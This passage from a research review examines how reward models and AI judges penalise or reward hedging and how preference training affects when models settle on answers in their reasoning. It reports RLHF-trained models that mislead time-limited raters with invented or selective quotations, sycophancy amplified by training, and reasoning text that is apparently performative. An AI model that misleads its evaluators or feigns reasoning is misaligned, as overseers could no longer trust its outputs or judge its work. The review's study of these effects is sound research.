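Sabouri and colleagues came closest to testing whether raters prefer reasoning that settles early. Their participants ranked advice that led them through the evidence step by step about the same as advice that gave only the decisive fact. But people, not language models, wrote that advice, and the experiment didn't vary where the conclusion appeared. A proper test would show raters two chains of thought with the same length, tone and final answer, one settling on the answer early and the other late.

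### When AI models do the rating

AI models that replace human raters have their own biases. The Seoul team gave five AI judges the same kind of task as its human participants, with a reference answer for each question. It also asked them to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct GPT-4 answers each judge accepted and the percentage of pairs in which it chose the correct response.

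| AI judge | Accepted correct answer: plain | Emphatic | Hedged | Chose correct response: both plain | Only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

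Most of the judges penalised hedging even when they were given the reference answer. Larger judges were usually less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct answers because they contained a hedge. In a further test, Llama-3-70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, that share fell to 22.8%, so training on this judge's preferences would teach a model to avoid expressing uncertainty.

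These judges are now old, but later studies also find AI judges that mark down uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored answers to job-interview questions, and each gave hedged answers lower scores than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Job interviews are an unusual case, since an employer may want confidence for its own sake. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human raters with three AI judges on a broader range of answers. The AI judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while the human raters tended to prefer the latter. This contrast combines concreteness with certainty, so certainty alone may not explain the difference.

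AI judges can also favour hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines VLFeedback, a collection of answers about images that GPT-4V rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The phrase "appears to be" and its variants occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. Such wording often suits a description of a picture, and a judge may reward it as careful observation. Hedging is distinct from vagueness, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) identifies as one of the two traits on which AI evaluators differ most from human preferences.

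A model could learn to sound certain from an AI judge that rates hedged answers lower, even if its users would have welcomed the hedges, or it could learn to hedge from a judge that favors hedging, like GPT-4V. Even two judges from the same company can differ. Adding hedges to correct answers made GPT-4o reject more of those answers and GPT-4-turbo accept slightly more. Developers therefore need to test the judge they use on the kind of answers it will rate.

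## Studies of reward models and of training on their scores

Raters' preference for confident answers can affect a language model only if the reward model learns that preference and training on its scores passes it on. Researchers can test the first step by having a reward model score two versions of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound. They can test the second by training a language model on the scores and measuring what changes.

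### Confidence ratings attached to answers

Leng and colleagues ran both tests. They started from RewardBench, a public collection of nearly 3,000 requests, each with a good answer and a worse one. They preceded each request with an instruction to answer and then rate one's confidence from 0 to 10. They then added a random rating to the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so the ratings were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

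Without confidence ratings, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. Leng and colleagues then gave it two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. It scored the high-confidence copy higher 97% of the time for the better answers and 87% of the time for the worse ones, though it should have favoured low confidence for the worse answers. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher 59% of the time.

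All 15 models in the study favoured high ratings, though some only mildly. They included language models trained with DPO, which can also score answers. One of these, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, favoured the high rating about 60% of the time.

Without the instruction about confidence, the bias was weaker in most models. ArmoRM favoured high ratings only 61% of the time for good answers and 53% for worse ones, and StableLM 2 12B Chat favoured low ratings. But the reward model that Leng and colleagues later used to train Llama 3 8B still favoured high ratings 92% of the time for good answers and 87% for worse ones.

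Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain numerical confidence ratings. The reward models may have generalised from confident wording, or they may associate high numbers with good reviews. The second explanation would make the test less relevant to ordinary answers.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues designed two changes to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, to remove the bias. Neither needs to know which answers are correct.

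The first, PPO-M, repairs the reward model before training starts. It uses four versions of each preference pair: the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, each with a high rating $h$ and a low rating $l$. Further training of the reward model $R$ minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards high confidence on chosen answers, and the second rewards low confidence on rejected ones. Before this change, the reward model for Llama 3 8B favoured high confidence ratings for 97% of good answers and 94% of worse ones, compared with 64% and 38% afterwards.

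The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The reward is then

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effect is reversed.

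Both repairs train a model to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly, even when those answers are wrong.

### How stated confidence changed

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts. One version used ordinary PPO with the unrepaired reward model and prompts that never asked for a confidence rating. A second kept that reward model but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model scored the ratings too. PPO-M used the second version's prompts with the repaired reward model.

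They measured the results with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. If a model is overconfident in every group, its accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average stated confidence. The table gives that sum as "implied confidence" for Llama 3 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages.

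| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8 | 20.8 | 93 | 41.1 | 46.1 | 87 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4 | 17.3 | 94 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 89 |
| PPO with rated answers | 77.5 | 22.2 | 100 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 99 |
| PPO-M | 77.1 | 12.1 | 89 | 47.0 | 39.9 | 87 |
| PPO-C | 77.0 | 4.6 | 82 | 44.6 | 34.9 | 79 |

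In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO raised stated confidence only slightly and had mixed effects on calibration. Across two models, six datasets and two ways of prompting, calibration error was lower after PPO than after SFT in 13 of 24 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. They nonetheless write that PPO made calibration worse.

Confidence rose much further when the reward model scored the ratings. On school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, this version of Llama was right 10.5% of the time, and its calibration error implies that it stated full confidence almost every time. PPO-M, which differs from this version only in its reward model, had an implied confidence about 11 points lower on CommonsenseQA. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can make a language model state more confidence.

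The effect was smaller in Mistral, where training on rated answers raised implied confidence on CommonsenseQA from 94% to 96%. The Mistral run used a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, and either may explain the difference.

The repairs did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. The repairs mostly lowered the models' confidence ratings, which were still a poor guide to which answers were right. On the two datasets in the table, a correct answer from a repaired model had only a 49% to 58% chance of getting a higher rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

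### Penalties for hedged answers

People rarely give numerical ratings in ordinary conversation, so a test with hedged wording is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model scored hedged openings far below plain ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested complete short answers on five reward models, four of them recent and among the best available. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

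Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The five models did not follow this order. They preferred the correct answer to a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. The drop was 9.4 points for an older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the recent ones.

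The penalty for hedging can be large. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. Another model had the opposite bias on one set of questions, scoring hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time.

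Hedging lowered scores even on questions where the reward model could not identify the correct answer. On such questions in the knowledge test MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time. Training on such scores does not reward a policy for expressing doubt where doubt is most appropriate.

Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a list of internal activations, $h$, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer's activations:

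$$h' = h-\alpha(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes the whole component along $p$. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to less than two points in every model, and in two models hedging now helped slightly. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" had mixed results. For each correct answer, Fein and colleagues compared the label a reward model favoured with the model's ability to pick that answer. The correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where it removed useful information along with the bias. A half-strength correction left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

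Fein and colleagues did not train language models on either the original or the corrected scores. Their audit is strong evidence that current reward models penalise hedging, but it does not show how much training on those scores would teach a language model to avoid hedging.

### How training can amplify a small bonus

Suppose a reward model scores confident wording 0.5 higher, which corresponds to a 62% preference for the confident answer when two answers are otherwise equal. As in the earlier example of a 60% preference, the exact solution to the RLHF objective amplifies this preference by multiplying the odds of the confident answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer before RLHF would give the confident one 99.3% of the time.

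The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model would match the raters' 62%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would reach 73%. Leng and colleagues used 0.05 for Mistral and 0.01 for Llama, but these values are hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote the confident version only 1% of the time, the same factor of 148 would raise that to 60%.

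Real answers also differ in ways other than wording. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a general condition for when a trait becomes more common. In the notation used here, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be higher among the starting model's answers with the trait than among those without it. This average heavily weights the highest-scoring answers.

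For example, suppose hesitant answers are always right and score 0. Confident answers are right 60% of the time, scoring 0.5 when right and −1.5 when wrong, for an average of −0.3. With $\beta$ at 10, training would make confident answers very slightly rarer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would turn an even split into about 99% confident answers, because the best confident answers outscore every hesitant one. Nearly all of those confident answers would be correct, since this reward model scores wrong answers lower. The bonus for confidence does more harm when the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

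Training usually only approximates the exact solution, as with PPO, and Shapira and colleagues note that limited data, model capacity and computing power can all change the outcome. They checked the direction of the effect on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, by comparing the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

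Shapira and colleagues then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Confidence could follow the same pattern, but they did not test this.

### Raters with limited time

Training on a reward model's scores may make a language model persuasive if persuasion is easier to achieve than accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reading questions and programming problems. For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run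 their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on judgements of arguments about similar questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming setting, the reward went to programs that passed the two easiest tests. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but it changed the raters' judgements considerably.

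| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

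The written arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. After training, the model tended to stick to its answer and support it with invented or selective quotations. The published examples state the answer before the argument, so they cannot show whether training made the model settle on an answer earlier, although the pattern resembles weak revision.

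Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. Because the language model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, the reward model could reward little except plausible arguments.

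Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time using full passages, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and prompts that had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but restored the original cuts, so the language model received shortened passages and the reward model received none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had made a large difference.

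Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters, so their corrected model's wrong answers might still fool people. Chandna and colleagues also report that Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as deliberate, since real raters cannot check long documents either. The original results therefore apply best when neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence, and they only weakly support claims about RLHF in general.

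### How one score reaches the reasoning

All of this concerns answers and arguments. To affect the chain of thought, the score must also change the tokens that come before the answer. In standard PPO, as Leng and colleagues describe it, the reward model gives one score at the last token of the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

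Training makes a high-scoring response more probable by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens throughout it, including those in any reasoning. The score doesn't identify which tokens raised it. Over many responses, training reinforces whatever tends to appear in the high-scoring ones. DPO also uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it trains the reasoning tokens if the preference pairs contain them.

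If the reward model's input includes the reasoning, its biases can affect the reasoning directly. Fein and colleagues found that AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% when it was long-winded. Training on such scores could shorten a chain of thought, though a model can still commit to an answer late in a short chain. Reward models may also favour shortcuts in reasoning, a possibility that the training experiments below address.

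If the reward model sees only the final answer, the effect should be weaker. This is an inference from the exact solution, and none of the studies in this section tested it. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the final answer. The exact solution becomes

$$\pi^*(z,a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(z,a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Every chain of thought that ends in the same answer text gets the same reward, so training leaves the relative proportions of those chains as they were in the starting model. Training can change the reasoning only because some kinds of reasoning lead to high-scoring answers more often than others.

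For example, suppose half of a model's chains commit early, and that early chains end in confident wording 80% of the time and late chains 40% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5 for confident wording and $\beta$ at 0.1, the share of confident answers would rise from 60% to 99.6%. The share of early chains would rise only from 50% to about 66%, because they are only twice as likely as late chains to get the bonus. If early and late chains were equally likely to end in confident wording, the share of early chains would not change. But if the reward model saw the reasoning and gave the 0.5 bonus for early commitment itself, the share of early chains would reach 99.3%.

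Real training could differ from this calculation in either direction. It may stop long before the optimum, which would leave the reasoning closer to the starting model. But the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes answers more assertive could also make the reasoning more assertive, even if the reward model scores only the answer.

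## Measurements of when a model settles on its answer

Training on confident answers could make a model settle earlier in its reasoning, but to test this we need to know when a model settles. The chain of thought doesn't show this reliably. A model may write that it will consider each option when its answer is already fixed, or state an answer and later drop it. Researchers therefore use forced answering, probes and steering instead.

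### How the methods work

Forced answering interrupts a model's reasoning to make it answer early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its chain of thought, then cut the text off after each sentence. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, which the model had to complete. This gives a list of answers, from the one the model gives with no reasoning to the one it gives at the end. The model has settled once the answers stop changing from one cut to the next.

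On a multiple-choice question, researchers can also measure the probability the model gives each option at every cut. Suppose two models are asked for 17 × 24, with the options (A) 398, (B) 408, (C) 418 and (D) 428. Both reason at length and choose B, which is correct. The table shows invented figures for the probability each model gives B at each cut, in per cent.

| Share of the reasoning written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
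|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (flat trajectory) | 92 | 93 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Model 2 (rising trajectory) | 26 | 31 | 55 | 94 | 97 |

Model 2 starts near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and then works out the product. Model 1 has the answer from the start, perhaps because the product was in its training data. However, a confidence trajectory tracks confidence in whatever final answer the model gives, so Model 1's row could look exactly the same if it had settled on the wrong answer, 418.

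Probes read the answer from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without interrupting it. Cox and colleagues built theirs from questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning began. Then they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

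$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

If the activations for a new question point in the direction $w$, the probe predicts "yes". Cox and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Tracking a model's answer through a long chain of thought is harder. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading a single token did little better than chance, so they used a probe that learns which of the tokens so far to weight most heavily.

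Steering tests whether the direction that a probe finds has any influence on the answer. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of that direction to its activations $x$:

$$x'=x+\alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model until it guesses at random, which would flip about half of its yes-or-no answers. Cox and colleagues therefore compared each push with an equally large one in an unrelated direction.

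### How early answers settle

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and judged whether the text had reached an answer. They measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where Gemini started out less accurate than the probe and had to catch up, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond, where the two improved at nearly the same rate. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

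Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the model's final answer had been above 90% from the beginning. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The line works in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. The model then identified the version specified in the question and switched to "None of the above", so even 90% confidence partway through a chain of thought does not mean that the answer is final.

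Datta and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. With Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer never changed, ignoring brief changes.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
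|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 98.8 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 80.2 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5 | 37.5 | 14.6 |

Reasoning almost never changed which tool the models chose, but it usually changed their answers to mathematics problems. The study used twice as many tool questions (1,000) as mathematics problems (500), which shifts the overall figure toward early settling.

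*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looks for the single sentence after which a model's confidence rises most, in tests of three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-20B's answers to one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one jump. The jump came after Gemma 4 had written 13% to 23% of its tokens and after GPT-OSS-20B had written 43% to 68%.

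To check that the text after the jump mattered less, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they altered 20% of those up to the jump. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the second case they also removed everything after the jump, including any text that might have corrected the errors.

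A sudden jump in each chain of thought can be consistent with the gradual rise that Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond. If ten chains each jump from 25% to 100% support, each at a different tenth of its length, their average rises gradually. Datta and colleagues also found that on GPQA-Diamond and two other hard tests, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

The studies disagree more seriously about whether the task or the model matters more, though both clearly make a difference. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, but they had excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes much of the contrast between easy and hard questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the task matters more. Li, Yang and colleagues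 measured how often a model's activations and its text agreed on whether the correct answer had arrived, and the two agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven tests. But models could differ greatly on the same test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Answers that probes find before the reasoning

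Cox and colleagues used probes to look for the answers of five instruction-tuned models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, before the models had written any reasoning. Across four tasks, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

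Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in unrelated directions. In some cases, a steered model then made false claims to support the new answer. One called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player to support its answer that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

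These flips are weaker evidence of an early decision than they appear. Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout its response, including while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have directly affected the choice of the last word. In the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, the probes had some success in predicting answers, but steering rarely changed them.

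Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did flip decisions by steering two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, but they studied a different kind of decision, whether to call a software tool or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of requests. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

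In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

The early prediction was not always final. It matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, and the probes became less accurate shortly after the reasoning began. A probe may also succeed by picking up information in the request. Some requests in one of the two sets could come with no tools, and a probe that detects an empty list can predict "no call" whether or not the model has decided.

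### Why school mathematics gives the opposite result

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that two instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, almost never settled on an answer early. The models worked through 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and Garcia forced an answer after each step. The table shows the percentage of these forced answers that were correct.

| Model | No reasoning | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Full reasoning |
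|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 49 |

After the first step, each model had the right answer to only about 4% of the problems it eventually solved, or four problems per model.

Cox and colleagues had tested the same two models, and their probes predicted the models' answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly. The task can explain the difference between the two results, but preference training can't, because the models had the same training in both. A model may recognise an anachronism at once, but it has to calculate the answer to a word problem. The form of the answer matters too, since a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a problem whose answer could be any number.

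The two studies also used different methods, but the pattern holds within a single method. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 for anachronisms and 0.690 for logical deduction.

A third method supports the same explanation. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated, at each token, the probability that Qwen3-4B-Instruct assigned to a "yes" verdict relative to a "no". They counted the model as settled once the probability of its eventual verdict reached at least 88% and stayed there. When asked whether the sum of four numbers is even, the model settled on average about 26 tokens into its response and stated its verdict at around token 43. When asked whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another, which is often obvious at a glance, it settled after about five tokens.

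The length of the reasoning also affects the result in any study that reports percentages, because long checking after a model settles can look like early commitment. Suppose two models each settle on an answer after 300 tokens. If one stops at 320 tokens and the other keeps checking until 1,500, the first settles 94% of the way through and the second 20%.

### What forced answers and probes can get wrong

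Forced answering puts the model in an unusual state because it has to answer partway through its reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that when the reasoning was cut very early, some models continued reasoning in the part of the response reserved for the answer. A strict answer format prevents this but may make the model output whatever number it has reached so far.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, kept the first 10% of each chain of thought that Qwen3-32B wrote for 500 competition problems. They then compared forced answers with free continuations, in which the model resumes its reasoning from that point and finishes normally. On 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the correct answer. Forced answers were correct on 34% of the problems.

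Some of the forced errors look like unfinished calculations. One problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, which is −50, and the forced answer was 50. Another defines $f(x)=2^x$ and asks for $\sqrt{f(f(f(f(1))))}$, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value of $f(f(1))$. All eight free continuations were correct on both problems.

Wang and Zhu describe this as a model knowing the answer before it can say it, but a simpler explanation is that the model can solve the problem from that point and works out the answer during the free continuation. Similarly, a student who has written one line of a long division may be almost certain to get the right result without yet knowing what it is. Another of their results also fits this explanation. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in the opening 10% with random ones, the success rate of free continuations fell by only 2.8 percentage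 points. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the model could also have ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again from the question.

Forced answers can also suggest a decision that the model hasn't made. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a common rule for saving computation, which stops a model once successive forced answers agree. When the agreement came early in the chain of thought, the agreed answer was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models were left to finish. The models went on to replace most of those early answers, so they had not committed to them in any useful sense. The study also cut off the reasoning at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. Early on, the wording affected the answer, which should not happen if the model has already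 settled on one.

An early forced answer may also be only the leading candidate among several. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced answer to forecasting questions matched its usual reasoned answer 67% of the time. But the forced answers had probability spread over several candidates, and reasoning mostly shifted that probability to the leading candidate.

These problems don't make every forced answer misleading. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested whether the method of choosing the forced answer exaggerates how often models reason themselves out of a correct answer. Taking the most probable answer and drawing answers at random gave similar counts.

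A chain of thought often mentions candidate answers before choosing one, and a probe placed just before such a mention may detect the upcoming word instead of a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends checking whether the probe still predicts the final answer when the model is about to write a different one. No one has tested whether this problem affects the results of Boppana and of Scalena.

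An answer that a probe can read may be easy to overturn. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning on the anachronism task with a misleading argument for the opposite answer. More than half the answers flipped in every model, even though the probes had read the original answers almost perfectly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test: it counts a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. On step-by-step calculations, that point came near the end, although the models could often give the right answer before writing anything.

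### When early settling is premature

Most of the early answers in these studies seem to be good. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with Qwen3-4B while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy.

But this kind of test cannot detect premature commitment to a wrong answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer early and never reconsiders it, it gives the same answer whether it is stopped early or allowed to finish, so accuracy doesn't change. When the remaining reasoning makes little difference, the model may have had nothing left to work out, or it may have failed to correct itself.

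Several other studies leave out wrong answers. Garcia, Wang and Zhu, and Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, so a model that was sure of a wrong one would not have counted as settled. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains of thought that made the correct answer much more probable. These studies describe when models reach correct answers, but they don't test whether models commit to wrong ones too early.

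In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model got about 16% of the questions wrong when it compared two sums. It had settled on eight of those wrong verdicts before stating them, on average 19 tokens before the verdict, compared with 31 tokens for all the answers to that task. This gives no sign that the wrong answers were the hasty ones, though eight cases are too few to prove much.

Model size further complicates these measurements. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer from the start of the reasoning much more accurately for the full DeepSeek-R1 than for its smaller distilled versions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. If larger models settle earlier because they recall more facts, ranking models by how early they settle would partly rank them by how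 much they know. Gai and colleagues do connect early confidence with flawed reasoning, but their evidence comes from training experiments.

To show that an early answer is premature, researchers would need to know what the model had considered when it settled. They could use questions that look easy but contain a detail that changes the answer, like the Python question or the car wash question, and record whether the model settles before considering that detail.

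None of these measurements shows that preference training causes early settling. Each study took finished models and varied the questions, the point of interruption or the activations. Comparing model families doesn't isolate preference training either, since families also differ in size, data and every other stage of training. Boppana and colleagues suggest instead that models keep reasoning after they have an answer because they learn mainly from outcome rewards, which do little to encourage short reasoning or an early answer.

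## Experiments on anchoring and revision during reasoning

An early answer does little harm if the model drops it once its reasoning supports a different one. To test whether models do this, researchers insert errors at the start of a chain of thought, compare first guesses with reasoned answers, or argue against an answer the model has given. The results depend heavily on where the objection comes from.

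### A wrong first step

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two small reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split each chain of thought at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, and made the model answer after the first part. When that answer was wrong, final accuracy was on average 40% lower than when it was right. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest.

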